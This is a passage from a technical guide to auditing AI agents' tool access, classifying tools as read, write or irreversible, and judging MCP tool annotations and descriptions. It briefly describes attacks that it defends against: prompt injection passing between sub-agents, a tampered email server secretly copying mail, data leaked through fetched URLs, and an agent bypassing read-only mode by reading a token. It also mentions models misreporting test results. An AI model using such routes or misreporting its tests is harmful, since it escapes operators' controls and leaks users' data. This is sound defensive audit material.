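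It is therefore worth saving each tool's full definition, including the permitted values of arguments such as `method`. Documentation doesn't always list these values. The README describes the `method` argument of `actions_run_trigger`, which starts and manages workflows, only as "The method to execute", so an auditor has to get the values from the definition that the running server returns or from the code.

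### Tools that nobody can list operation by operation

A general-purpose tool has no useful list of methods. Errico and colleagues give the example of `execute_sql` on the official server of Snowflake, a data-storage company, which accepts any database query. A shell is even harder to inventory, because the agent can write a new program and run it. An auditor who tried to add every possible command would never finish step 5.

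What an auditor can record is the boundary around the tool, meaning the limits that other software enforces on it:

| Tool | Boundary to record |
|---|---|
| Shell | The operating-system account, the folders it can read and change, the settings it inherits, and the addresses that the firewall allows |
| Browser | The addresses it can open, and the sites where it is already logged in |
| Database query | The login's permissions on each table |
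| Web request | The permitted addresses, and the credentials it can attach |

The first pass over the developer's laptop used such a boundary. Recording "every program and file the developer can use" as one item made the search finite. If nobody can say where the boundary lies, the auditor should record everything the account can do. That entry is correct until somebody sets a tighter limit, though it may look alarmist.

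Errico and colleagues recommend replacing general tools with ones built for a specific use, such as `get_revenue_for_month(month, year)`. With ten years of data, that tool has 120 possible calls, all of which read the same kind of figure. But somebody has to build and maintain it, and analysts can't use it to answer questions nobody foresaw. These drawbacks are minor for an agent that runs the same report every morning. For an agent that explores data, the operator will probably have to keep the query tool and rely on its boundary.

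### Sub-agents and workflows

Some tools start another agent. On GitHub's server, `assign_copilot_to_issue` hands a task to Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, and can add instructions. An agent that can't edit code itself can use this tool to get code written. The auditor has to run the same procedure on the second agent, with that agent's tools and credentials, and add the result to the first agent's inventory. If the first agent can write the second one's instructions, a prompt injection could also pass from one to the other.

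In their design, Parkinson and colleagues treat sub-agents as potentially hostile, but they leave open how to stop a chain of agents from holding more access than any one of them could hold alone. Until somebody solves that, an auditor can't assume that a sub-agent has less access than its parent.

A workflow can extend an agent's reach even when no other agent is involved. Suppose the shop's repository has a workflow that publishes the website whenever the main branch changes. The agent's `push_files` tool, which is in GitHub's default set, only writes files to a repository, but with this workflow a push to main can also change what customers see. The tool's definition doesn't show this, so the auditor has to read the workflows as well.

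### Tools that appear, change or come back

An inventory can go out of date while the agent is running. Errico and colleagues report that almost all MCP hosts enable new tools automatically when a server adds them. If an update added a `delete_repository` tool to a remote server, connected agents could call it without anyone's approval. They recommend keeping a list of approved tools and using software that blocks anything else and notifies an administrator. The inventory can also change from inside the host, since Pi can extend itself with new packages as it runs.

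An MCP server can announce a change to its tool list with a message named `notifications/tools/list_changed`, and an operator can log these messages for the auditor. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaughan, 2026) shows them reaching OpenAI's Codex coding agent over a connection that stays open. Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) lets hosts keep a copy of the tool list for as long as the server allows. The host's copy may therefore be older than the server's list, so it is worth saving both.

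The same version made lists easier to reproduce because `tools/list` no longer varies from one connection to another (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). An auditor who opens a separate connection with the agent's credential should now get the agent's list. Servers on older versions may still behave differently. In autumn 2025, for example, GitHub's server had a toolset named "dynamic" for turning on other toolsets, so an agent could lengthen its own list mid-task (GitHub, 2025). The June 2026 README no longer lists that toolset. If an agent has such a tool, everything the tool can turn on belongs in the inventory from the start.

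A server can also change what a tool does without changing its list of tools. Errico and colleagues report that in September 2025 somebody altered an unofficial server for the email service Postmark so that its `send_email` tool secretly copied every message to an attacker. The server had about 1,500 downloads a week. Users who ran the latest version automatically, as many do, began to leak mail. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38* that MCP has no mandatory check on a server's identity or the integrity of its content. For a local server, the operator can record the exact version and refuse automatic updates. A remote server's owner can change the code at any time, and the operator can't inspect it.

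#### Disabled tools

Majeed and colleagues found that 77.2% of applications let users switch servers or tools on and off. A year earlier, Errico and colleagues had complained that most hosts offer no easy way to restrict an agent to a safe subset of tools. Both can be true because a switch for a whole server doesn't let users choose among its tools.

How the auditor lists a disabled tool depends on who can turn it back on. If only an administrator can, the auditor lists it as disabled and names the administrator. If the agent can edit the file that contains the switch, it can reach the tool, perhaps after a restart.

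An agent may be able to write to GitHub even when GitHub's server is in read-only mode. In this mode, the server skips write tools even if the configuration lists them by name. But the README also suggests keeping the token in a `.env` file, with file permissions that stop other users of the machine from opening it. An agent with a shell usually runs under the owner's account, so it can read the token and send a write request straight to GitHub. Read-only mode limits an agent only if it has no other way to get the token, so for an agent with a shell, the token itself has to be restricted to read access.

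### Testing the list from inside

The inventory so far is a prediction based on settings, documents and code. An auditor can check it by running tests where the agent runs, under the same account and with the same settings. A test from an administrator's laptop would only measure the laptop's access. It is better to run the tests with an ordinary script than to ask the model to run them, because a model may skip a test or misreport the result.

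The script checks which network addresses the agent can reach by trying to connect to the services the agent needs, the company's internal systems, and an ordinary outside website. On a cloud machine, it also tries the internal address from which the provider issues credentials to programs. A service that responds with a password prompt counts as reachable, since the agent lacks only the password. If the agent is supposed to be cut off from the internet, a response from the outside website shows that it isn't.

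**Files.** The script lists the files that the account can open and searches them for credentials. Many credentials have a recognizable form. GitHub's classic tokens begin with `ghp_` and its fine-grained ones with `github_pat_`, so a plain text search will find them. The script should record each credential's location and type but never the secret itself, because that would make the test report another readable file containing tokens.

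**Identities.** For each credential, the script queries the service to find out which account the credential belongs to. GitHub's server has a tool for this, `get_me`, which takes no arguments and returns the profile of the account in use. If it returns the developer's name where the audit record has a service account, the record is wrong. GitHub's *PAT Scope Filtering* also describes how to get a token's scopes. For a classic token, GitHub's API lists them in the `X-OAuth-Scopes` response header. The server can't detect fine-grained tokens' scopes this way, so the auditor has to check the token's settings or try individual operations.

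Tests that change or delete something need a disposable target, such as an empty repository with the same permissions as the real ones. A deletion test on a live database could do the damage the audit is meant to prevent.

If a connection or login succeeds, the agent has that access regardless of what is documented, but a failure rules out only one route at one moment. The service may have been down, or another program on the machine may take a different route through the firewall. A failed result is more convincing if the test also fails with a second program and at another time.

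The auditor adds to the inventory anything that responds unexpectedly, then returns to step 4 with it. For instance, an unknown database login may open tables that contain further credentials, which the earlier passes would have missed.

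## How should a tool be marked read, write or irreversible?

A tool's mark depends on its worst permitted call, meaning the call whose effect would be hardest to undo. "Permitted" covers everything that the tool's arguments, its credential and the controls outside the model let through, however rarely the agent would attempt it. The auditor assumes that each call succeeds and asks two questions:

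1. Can any permitted call change something, or send data outside the system? If none can, the tool is a read.
2. Can the operator undo every one of those effects in time? If so, the tool is a write. If not, or if nobody knows, it is irreversible.

With the marks in the order read < write < irreversible, the rule is

mark(tool) = max { mark(*c*) : *c* is a permitted call },

so a tool with a thousand harmless calls and one final one is irreversible.

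A tool's name may not show the most harmful call it allows. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools on 20 MCP servers into five classes of reversibility, with help from an AI system. One of the system's suggestions put `browser_find` in the lowest class, for calls that only read, even though the tool has an option that names an output file.

The auditor also has to decide which companies count as inside the system. Looking up a charge gives the shop's payment provider no new information, because the provider already holds the charge records, but searching the web for a customer's name discloses that name to the search company. Most calls also leave small traces, such as log entries, which the auditor can ignore after checking that nobody relies on them. A tool that opens emails, for instance, may clear the "unread" flag, which some teams use as their to-do list.

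### Four conditions for undoing a change

In classical planning theory, as *POLAR* (2026) summarizes it, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the initial state. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) deals with actions that can turn out in several ways, and looks for a way back from every possible outcome within a budget. That matches the audit's focus on the worst case. But the classical definition doesn't consider who carries out the later actions, how soon anyone notices the mistake, or who has seen the result. For an audit, a change counts as undoable only if all four of these conditions hold:

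1. An inverse exists, so something can restore the earlier state.
2. The operator can run the inverse, and the agent can't disable it.
3. The time allowed for undoing exceeds the time it takes to notice the mistake.
4. Nobody outside has already acted on the effect.

The first condition often fails because nobody saved the old data. A tool that updates a customer's address can undo its own change only if somebody has a record of the old address. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) similarly treats an agent's change as irreversible if the correction would need data that the agent can't get.

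A documented inverse may also be incomplete. Waghmare and Sufi created a table in SQLite and then deleted it, but the deletion left behind an internal table that SQLite had added for numbering rows. They also found that the documented way to undo a commit in git did not restore all of the information about a merge in progress. The operator should therefore try the inverse on a test copy and compare the result with the original.

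PocketOS failed the second condition because it needed help from Railway's staff to recover its data. Waghmare and Sufi likewise require that whoever does the restoring can already do it without anyone else's help. The coding agent on the developer's laptop fails differently, because it can delete the shop's backups by editing the nightly job. Those backups therefore can't justify marking any of its other tools as write.

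The third condition is that *W* > *D* + *R*, where *W* is how long undoing remains possible, *D* is how long it takes somebody to notice the problem, and *R* is how long the repair takes. The service sets *W*, but *D* depends on the operator's habits. An agent that works at night with nobody watching has a longer *D* than the same agent during office hours.

The auditor assigns the mark before any call happens, so for the fourth condition they must judge whether an outsider could act before the operator undoes the change. Learning something counts as acting, because the operator can't make a recipient forget it. Waghmare and Sufi also require that no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

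Few tools qualify as writes when these conditions are applied strictly. Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings put 31 of the 536 tools in the class for changes that the operator can reverse exactly. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools that included all 31, and gave that rating to only two. This is weak evidence about the tools, because Sufi co-wrote the study and mostly approved batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. The reasons for the disagreements are more useful, and included different assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change (the fourth condition) and who could carry out the recovery (the second). An auditor who marks a tool as a write should therefore note how it meets each condition, so that a colleague can challenge a particular assumption.

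### Difficult cases

#### A web fetch

A tool that only downloads web pages is irreversible if the agent can choose any URL, because the agent can disclose anything it has read by putting it in the URL. For example, if an agent reads a customer's record and then opens a page on a stranger's site with a URL ending in `?note=14+Elm+Street`, whoever runs the site can find the customer's street in the server's log. The tool is a read if software outside the model limits it to sites that count as inside the system.

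Fetching a web page leaves the page unchanged, but it gives the site's owner information. Other classifications treat fetching as harmless. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) lists it with reading a file, as an action that leaves the world unchanged.

Waghmare and Sufi tested how much this matters on 2,158 recorded runs from two benchmarks, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A planted attack reached its goal in 47 runs, and they could identify the responsible call in 29 of those. A rule that distinguished only reads from writes would have paused 18 of the 29 calls for approval. Their own rule also pauses a web fetch if the agent has already read data and the operator hasn't approved the destination. It would have paused all 29, the other 11 because of its condition on web fetches. In 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have raised the number of approval requests only from 1,895 to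 1,904.

Nobody reran the agents, so the result doesn't show what a person would have approved or what the agent would have done next. The low number of requests also reflects the tasks in those benchmarks. A research agent that reads private files and browses all day would probably trigger many more.

#### A database query

The developer's `run_sql` tool can have any of the three marks, depending on the database role (the set of permissions attached to its login):

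| The role permits | Worst permitted call | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the orders table | Reading every order | Read |
| Reading orders and adding rows to an internal notes table | Adding false notes, which staff can find and delete | Write |
| Changing or deleting any table | Deleting the orders table | Irreversible, unless a tested backup meets all four conditions |

Some servers try to make such a tool safe by accepting only queries that begin with `SELECT`, the command for reading. Waghmare and Sufi warn that such a query may still change data by calling a function. Restricting the database role's permissions is more reliable, although the auditor still has to check which functions the role can run.

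A tool marked read may still return sensitive data. For example, the first row of the table could include a tool that reads every customer's home address. Parkinson and colleagues also count reading private data as a read, and track its sensitivity separately.

#### A draft and a sent email

Saving a draft changes a mailbox that the operator controls, so it is a write, as long as no other program sends drafts automatically. Sending the email is irreversible. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email "compensable", because the sender can follow it with a correction. But if the email contained another customer's details, a correction doesn't remove them from the recipient's inbox or memory. Some mail programs briefly hold a message so that the sender can cancel it, but when an agent runs unattended, nobody is likely to notice a mistake in time.

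Calendar tools are harder to judge because a new event may notify its guests. Waghmare and Sufi classify a change with incidental notifications by whether the operator can reverse the change itself. Under this audit's stricter definitions, a calendar tool that can invite outsiders is irreversible unless the operator turns notifications off, because a notification discloses information to those outsiders.

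#### Overwriting and deleting a file

A tool that overwrites a file without keeping the old version is irreversible. If version history is kept, the tool can be marked write, but only if the agent can't delete old versions or turn the history off.

Restoring an old version can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had a simulated agent edit a file, added a later edit by somebody else, and tried three ways of undoing the agent's change. Restoring the whole file brought back the original text but erased the later edit. The second method restored the file only if nobody had changed it after the agent did. The third merged the versions, which worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits to be resolved later. Similarly, deleting a database table that the agent created also deletes any rows colleagues have since added. The operator should test restores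 of shared data with a later edit by someone else in place.

How to mark a deletion tool with a recovery period depends mostly on the third condition. Suppose deleted folders stay in a recycle bin for 30 days. If staff use a folder every day, they will notice it is gone by the next morning, so the tool is a write. If they open it only for the quarterly accounts, they may not notice for 90 days, so the tool is irreversible for that folder. A second tool that empties the recycle bin would make deletion irreversible in both cases, because the agent could call one tool after the other.

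#### A payment with a refund

A refund returns the money after a mistaken charge, but the charge may already have overdrawn the customer's account or caused another payment to fail. The refund is a compensating action, a later action meant to cancel an earlier one, and it may not undo those effects, so the charging tool is still marked irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi argue more generally that the existence of a refund or delete operation doesn't show that all the consequences are limited.

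Some operators will find this rule too strict for small charges, and they can handle those by setting a limit on the amount. But if an operator marks every refundable payment as a write, the agent may charge a thousand customers before anyone checks.

### When to split a tool

If a tool's calls would get different marks, the tool gets the mark of its worst call. Suppose the shop has a `manage_order` tool that can either look up an order or cancel it and notify the customer. The tool is marked irreversible, so a cautious operator would require approval even for a lookup. If the developer splits it into `get_order` and `cancel_order`, the first is marked read and only the second needs approval.

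Splitting a tool is worthwhile when the agent often needs the milder calls and ordinary software can reliably separate them from the others. Each half should have its own credential, because otherwise a fault in the server behind `get_order` could still cancel orders. Shell commands don't divide neatly into safe and unsafe ones, so splitting a shell wouldn't help.

The operator could instead keep one tool and have the host apply a different mark to each kind of argument. Waghmare and Sufi's software does this, and they advise writing rules that recognize a specific safe form rather than dangerous words. Anything the rules don't recognize keeps the tool's most severe class. Their software gave the expected class in all 738 checks, but they derived the expected answers from the rules, so the checks show that the software follows its rules without testing whether the rules are right.

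More tools can make the model's choice harder. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* reports that some agents manage more than 15 distinct tools, while others struggle with fewer than 10 that overlap. Separate tools for looking up and cancelling an order should cause little confusion, because the two jobs are clearly different. Five slightly different tools for cancelling an order would probably cause more.

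### Why one scale can't describe every effect

The three marks rank tools by whether the operator can undo their effects. Other properties matter too when an agent makes several calls and some of them fail. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, identify five:

| Property | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotence | Repeating a call has the same result as making it once | Deleting a file |
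| Invertibility | Another call can cancel the effect | Renaming a file, then restoring its old name |
| Timing | When the effect becomes final or visible, and whether the caller can control that | A draft that waits until somebody sends it |
| Determinism | The same call always has the same effect | Setting a price to $20 |
| Commutativity | Two calls have the same result in either order | Adding 3 and adding 5 to a stock count |

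An operation can be safe to repeat but not to reorder, or the reverse, so idempotence and commutativity don't fit on a single scale. Adding 1 to a stock count of 10 gives 11, but repeating the call gives 12, so addition isn't idempotent. Two additions do commute, since adding 3 and then 5 gives the same total as adding 5 and then 3. Deleting a file is idempotent, because deleting it twice has the same result as deleting it once. It doesn't commute with creating the file, because deleting and then creating leaves a file, while creating and then deleting leaves none. Addition is therefore safer when two agents work at once, and deletion is safer to retry after a lost reply. Commutativity also depends on which two calls are combined, so it isn't a property of a single tool.

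Read-only and idempotent actions are easy to confuse. Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" for actions that change nothing, but their formula says only that performing the action twice is equivalent to performing it once. Deleting a file also satisfies that formula, even though it changes something.

#### The effect-history model

Trofimov and Novikov's model keeps a history of the agent's work that separates what happened in the world from what the agent's software has observed. An *attempt* is one try at an operation. It may produce an effect, and the outcome may then appear to the software as confirmed, failed or unknown. An effect *survives* if it happened and nothing later cancelled it. The whole task, called a workflow, ends by committing (going ahead) or aborting. A run is safe if the surviving effects are consistent with that ending.

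They list eight ways in which this can go wrong, which they call anomalies:

| Anomaly | What goes wrong | What would help prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | One intended action happens twice | An identifier that lets the service ignore repeats |
| Missing effect | The task goes ahead without something it needed | A reliable way to check the outcome |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent cancels something that may never have happened | Checking the outcome before compensating |
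| Residue | An aborted task leaves an effect behind | A compensating action that works, or a delay before the effect is final |
| Premature effect | An effect goes out before the task is settled | A price quote, a trial run or a hold that expires |
| Contaminated effect | A lasting effect depends on one that the agent later cancels | Tracking which effects depend on others |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents change the same thing and the order matters | Software that puts the changes in order |
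| Phantom compensation | An outsider's reaction outlasts the effect that caused it | Control over who sees the effect, and when |

Trofimov and Novikov's list doesn't cover security breaches or an agent's bad plans, such as booking the wrong city. They also leave formal proofs for later work.

#### A trip with a 1,500 euro budget

In their first example, an agent has 1,500 euros for a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they cost 1,600 euros. The agent aborts the trip and cancels the hotel, but the non-refundable flight remains as a residue, and the traveller has spent 900 euros without getting a trip.

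Marking each tool wouldn't reveal the budget problem, because each booking was affordable by itself, but it would show that booking the cancellable hotel first is safer. The agent would then have 800 euros left, find that the flight costs 900, and be able to cancel the hotel without having bought the flight. Getting both prices before booking anything would be better still, if the two companies offer quotes.

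#### A duplicated payment

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice for 400 euros and the confirmation gets lost:

| Step | In the world | What the agent's software knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bank pays the supplier 400 euros | Nothing yet |
| 2 | The confirmation gets lost | Outcome unknown |
| 3 | The agent sends the request again | Outcome unknown |
| 4 | The bank pays another 400 euros | The payment succeeded |

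The supplier now has 800 euros, while the agent's software has confirmation of one payment. The other obvious reactions at step 3 carry risks too. If the agent assumes the payment went through and it didn't, the invoice stays unpaid. If the agent requests a refund for a payment that never happened, the refund is a mistake. Waiting creates no new error but leaves the task unfinished.

The bank could prevent the duplicate by accepting an identifier with each payment and ignoring a second request with the same one. The payment tool would still be irreversible, since the first payment may be wrong, but it would be much safer to retry. The auditor can use the limits column to record whether a tool has this protection.

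#### An offer withdrawn too late

Suppose an agent sends a supplier an offer, the supplier orders materials to fill it, and the company then withdraws the offer. None of the agent's tools can cancel the supplier's order. Under the fourth condition, a `send_offer` tool is therefore irreversible even if the agent also has a `withdraw_offer` tool. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the only general protection is to control whether and when an outsider sees the effect.

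That protection isn't always available. An agent negotiating for someone has to send an offer before it can learn how the other side reacts, but the operator can still limit what the agent may offer.

### How other schemes classify access

AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* sorts Amazon's cloud operations into List, Read, Tagging, Write and Permissions management. The Write level covers creating, modifying and deleting, so creating an empty storage container and deleting one get the same label. An auditor who copied these labels would lose the distinction between write and irreversible.

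Unlike the three marks, AWS's scheme identifies operations that change who can access what. It puts some of them in two levels. For example, it lists `DetachRolePolicy`, which removes a set of permissions from a role, under both Permissions management and Write. The auditor should mark a tool that grants access by the worst call the new access would make possible, because the agent can make that call before the operator withdraws the grant.

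GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* describes five roles, each a set of permissions for people. In order of increasing access, they are Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin. Their names can mislead an auditor because the roles are ranked by how much a person may do, not by whether the operator could undo it. Someone with the Read role can open issues, comment, and edit the wikis of public repositories. An agent with those permissions could publish private data in a public repository, so its tools could be irreversible even though its role is called Read. Deleting a repository requires the Admin role, but someone with the Write role can already publish packages and delete other people's comments.

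OpenAI's guide comes closer to an audit. It recommends rating each tool's risk as low, medium or high according to factors such as whether it can write, whether its actions are reversible, what account permissions it needs, and its financial impact. The rating can trigger an extra check or a request to a person. But the guide doesn't explain how to weigh the factors. An irreversible $5 payment and a reversible change to 10,000 records might both be rated medium, for opposite reasons, and the rating alone wouldn't show which safeguard each one needs. The audit record therefore keeps the mark, the scope and the maximum damage in separate columns.

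NIST, the US standards agency, published *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts. Its grid has three levels of access (read-only, constrained write and write) and also separates trusted from untrusted environments. A coding agent in a trusted repository and an agent that operates a whole computer both have write access, but the second may read text from strangers. Workshop participants raised reversibility as a question about risk, but the grid doesn't include it.

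### Are three marks enough?

A single irreversible class seems too coarse, because it groups a $5 refund with the deletion of a production database. Zhai and colleagues have a separate class for actions the agent can compensate for, and Waghmare and Sufi have five classes. Large platforms have also found they needed more levels. GitHub once had only read, write and admin roles. Its *Delegate responsibilities with expanded repository permissions* (2019) announced two more, added because project owners had been giving people more access than their jobs required. AWS started with four access levels and later added Tagging.

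The marks have a narrower purpose than those levels, which is to help the operator choose how to treat each tool. An operator can usually let reads run freely, let writes run with a tested way to undo them, and put irreversible calls behind a limit or an approval. The size of the loss goes in the damage column, where the refund and the database get very different figures. A fourth mark would help only if the operator planned to treat the tools in that group differently. A cancellable hotel booking may well deserve different treatment from a final payment, but the operator can handle that by allowing irreversible calls below a certain loss.

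In Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings, 448 of the 536 tools (84%) fall into the lowest or highest of the five classes. Finer distinctions among the middle three classes would therefore affect about one tool in six, though the later review suggests many of those ratings are unsettled.

Parkinson and colleagues use numbers to rank how powerful an agent's access is, and they state that these numbers don't estimate damage. Their scheme limits how long an agent can hold extra access, but private data can leak in seconds. When misuse of the access can't be undone, they recommend either banning it or requiring approval for each use.

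*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) tries to measure the loss directly. Its software assigns each action the expected loss after recovery, adds up these losses for each principal, and refuses or escalates the next action if it would push the total over a budget. This requires a loss estimate for every kind of effect, and actual losses can exceed the recorded total if the estimates are wrong or one event causes many losses at once.

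The paper does describe a problem that the marks miss. In its example, fifty purchasing agents see the same jump in a supplier's price and all decide to buy at once. Each purchase is within that agent's own limit, but together the agents overspend. A mark describes one tool and the damage column describes one call, so an operator who runs many agents also needs a spending limit that they all share.

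## Can the labels that tools carry be trusted?

Marking tools from the annotations they already carry is faster than reading the code behind each one, but less reliable. Annotations are optional, the server's author writes them, and nothing in MCP checks whether they are true. An annotation can give an auditor a reason to examine a tool more closely, but it is weak evidence that the tool is safe.

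### The four annotations

MCP gained annotations in the version of its specification dated 26 March 2025. Apart from a display title, there are four, and each is either true or false. The Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest a use for each:

| Annotation | What "true" means | Value if the author leaves it out | What a host could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
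| `destructiveHint` | A change may destroy something, and not only add to it | True | Show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True | Check the output for hostile text if true |

A host that follows the cautious defaults assumes that a tool with no annotations may destroy data, can't safely be called twice, and interacts with the outside world. `destructiveHint` applies only to tools that aren't read-only.

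Even accurate annotations don't translate directly into the audit's marks. An honest author could label the shop's refund tool like this:

```json
"annotations": {
  "readOnlyHint": false,
  "destructiveHint": false,
  "idempotentHint": false,
  "openWorldHint": true
}
```

None of MCP's four annotations covers whether the operator can undo a change in time, so they can differ from the audit's classification. A refund tool can fairly be labeled "not destructive" because a refund adds a payment and deletes nothing, but the audit marks it irreversible. The audit also marks a tool that fetches any web page as irreversible, though that tool can truthfully carry `readOnlyHint: true`. A tool that overwrites files is destructive in MCP's sense, but the audit may class it as a write if the operator keeps old versions.

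### The dispute over untrusted hints

During review of the proposal for annotations, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers agreed that the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it, but he wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable" (the client is the part of the host that talks to a server). Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title. As a compromise, the specification calls all annotations hints, requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

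Spahr-Summers's objection is stronger against reassuring labels than against warnings. Labeling a deletion tool read-only may get a host to skip its confirmation, while labeling a harmless tool destructive usually only adds a prompt. An auditor can therefore accept a warning from any server, but should accept a reassurance only with other evidence. Honest authors also mislabel tools, for example when they add a feature and forget to update the label.

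In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers described what they thought annotations could do. A host might automatically approve read-only tools from a trusted server. A company that runs its own servers could base its rules on their annotations, but annotations from a server on the internet are informative at best. A policy engine, software that applies rules to calls, could combine annotations with other signals, for instance to block open-world tools once the agent has read private data. The maintainers admit that most hosts don't yet make such distinctions and simply trust a server once it is installed.

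The maintainers also warned that an annotation doesn't make the model resist an injected instruction and that an untrusted server can supply false annotations. They said nobody should rely on a label to keep data from leaving, which requires network controls or a sandbox. Five new annotations were then under discussion, and the maintainers proposed a test for any new one: if it is useful only when it is true, its author is asking for a contract that other software has to enforce.

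The maintainers describe confirmation prompts as the most common use of annotations, but few hosts seem to rely on them. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) traced how 41 open-source hosts and development kits handle an ordinary MCP call by default. In 39 of them, a destructive label changed nothing, because the host either always asked for confirmation or never did. OpenAI's Codex CLI uses annotations to decide whether to ask, and the VS Code editor skips its prompt for tools labelled read-only. An operator who labels tools carefully should therefore check that the host responds to the labels.

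Yao and colleagues also estimate that about 5% of the destructive tools in their main sample carried a read-only or non-destructive annotation and had no confirmation step of their own. The share rose to at least 10.6% when they added tools that their first search had missed. Some developers may have labeled their tools honestly, since the study counts sending a message or moving money as destructive, and a developer could reasonably call either one additive.

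### How many tools have annotations?

Trofimov and Novikov took a census of tool annotations alongside their work on anomalies. They started with a 27 July 2026 snapshot of the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers, which listed 18,688 distinct servers. They left out about half, which had no remote address, because examining them would have meant running strangers' code. They sent `tools/list` to the other 9,234 without logging in. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools, and nearly all the rest failed to connect.

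Overall, 74% of the tools had at least one annotation, but a single publisher, Pipeworx, raised that share. It accounted for 44,227 tools, or 45% of the total, and all of them had all four annotations. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% had none. One combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) covered 39.9% of all tools but only 7.3% of those from publishers other than Pipeworx. Trofimov and Novikov describe this combination as the dominant publisher's template, and they caution that a field's presence is weak evidence that anybody chose its value.

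The label of most interest to an auditor, `destructiveHint`, was present on 65.8% of tools, but mostly next to `readOnlyHint: true`, where it has no meaning. Only 12.9% of all tools had a `destructiveHint` that applied, and 3.1% were labelled destructive. Excluding Pipeworx hardly changes these two figures (11.7% and 3.2%).

The census recorded only the tools' labels. Trofimov and Novikov called no tool and read no server's code, so they can't say how many of the read-only labels are true. The share of tools labelled destructive, 3.1%, also isn't an estimate of how many tools actually are. Another 26% had no annotations at all, so a host that applied the cautious defaults would treat at least 29% of the tools as destructive. This may help explain why hosts are reluctant to follow the defaults, since users would see many warnings about harmless tools.

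Two smaller counts used different samples. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from the registry servers that run on the user's own machine and come from npm, a directory of JavaScript packages. He started each one once, in August 2026, without repairing it or supplying a password. Of the 195 that worked, 194 offered tools, and of those, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected the definitions of 1,856 tools from 100 popular server projects on GitHub and found annotations on 325.

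| Sample | Tools | Share with no annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Remote servers in the registry | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Random draw of local npm servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| 100 popular GitHub projects | 1,856 | 82.5% |

It isn't clear whether popular servers are better labelled. Afsar found that only 41.5% of tools lacked annotations in a hand-picked set of well-known servers, and he concluded that such sets make annotations look more common than they are. But the GitHub projects were also popular, and they had the lowest coverage of all. An auditor who leaves out the one large publisher should expect about half of the tools, and perhaps many more, to have no annotations.

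### Do descriptions match the code?

Descriptions are more common and more detailed than annotations. The model also relies on them to choose a tool, so a tool's author has a reason to make them useful. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers written in Python.

They treat a tool as a description *D*, which includes its name and argument schema, together with its code *C*. Let *F* be the functions that each one implies and *E* the effects on the surroundings. The two are inconsistent if

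*F*(*D*) ≠ *F*(*C*) or *E*(*C*) ⊈ *E*(*D*).

Under the second condition, a description is inconsistent with the code if it leaves out an effect the code has, but not if it warns about an effect that never happens.

For each tool, their software collects the function that runs first, the project's own functions that it calls (up to three levels down), and any sensitive operations such as web requests. It then prompts a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the description and the code, once to judge whether they are consistent and once to judge whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers conflict, the software uses a third prompt to compare the reasons and decide. Both questions were needed because, in a sample checked by people, the first alone found only 47% of the real mismatches, while the second found all of them but raised many more false alarms.

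The software sorts mismatches into seven types. The examples are invented, and except where the table gives another description, the tool's description is "Search local files by name":

| Type | What the code does in the example |
|---|---|
| Undeclared function | It also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | It searches only local files, although the description also mentions the cloud |
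| Misclaimed function | It deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | It searches by name, but the description is only "Process local files" |
| Heavy use of resources | It first builds an index of the whole disk |
| Undisclosed change | It opens the folder's permissions to every user |
| Data leak | It uploads the search text to an outside server |

Of the 19,200 tools, 17,030 had both a usable description and usable code. The software classified 1,907 of these as inconsistent, which is 11.2% of the usable pairs and 9.9% of all the tools. Such tools appeared on 35% of the servers. The other 2,170 tools had no description. One likely reason is that MCP's Python kit uses the comment at the top of a function as the tool's description unless the author supplies another, and some authors write neither.

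Overclaiming was the most common type, at 35.4% of the mismatches. Often it means only that a described feature doesn't exist yet, which is inconvenient but not dangerous, but sometimes the missing feature is a safeguard. According to one tool's description, a person had to approve each order before it went to a trading exchange, but the code submitted orders directly. Another tool was described as running database queries "safely", but it ran any query, including ones that change data.

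The three types of undisclosed effect made up 24.8% of the mismatches, or roughly 2.8% of the usable pairs. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since the study counted each tool only under its main type. One such tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded each file to an outside company. An auditor who relied on the description would have classified it as a read tool.

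#### How accurate is the 11.2%?

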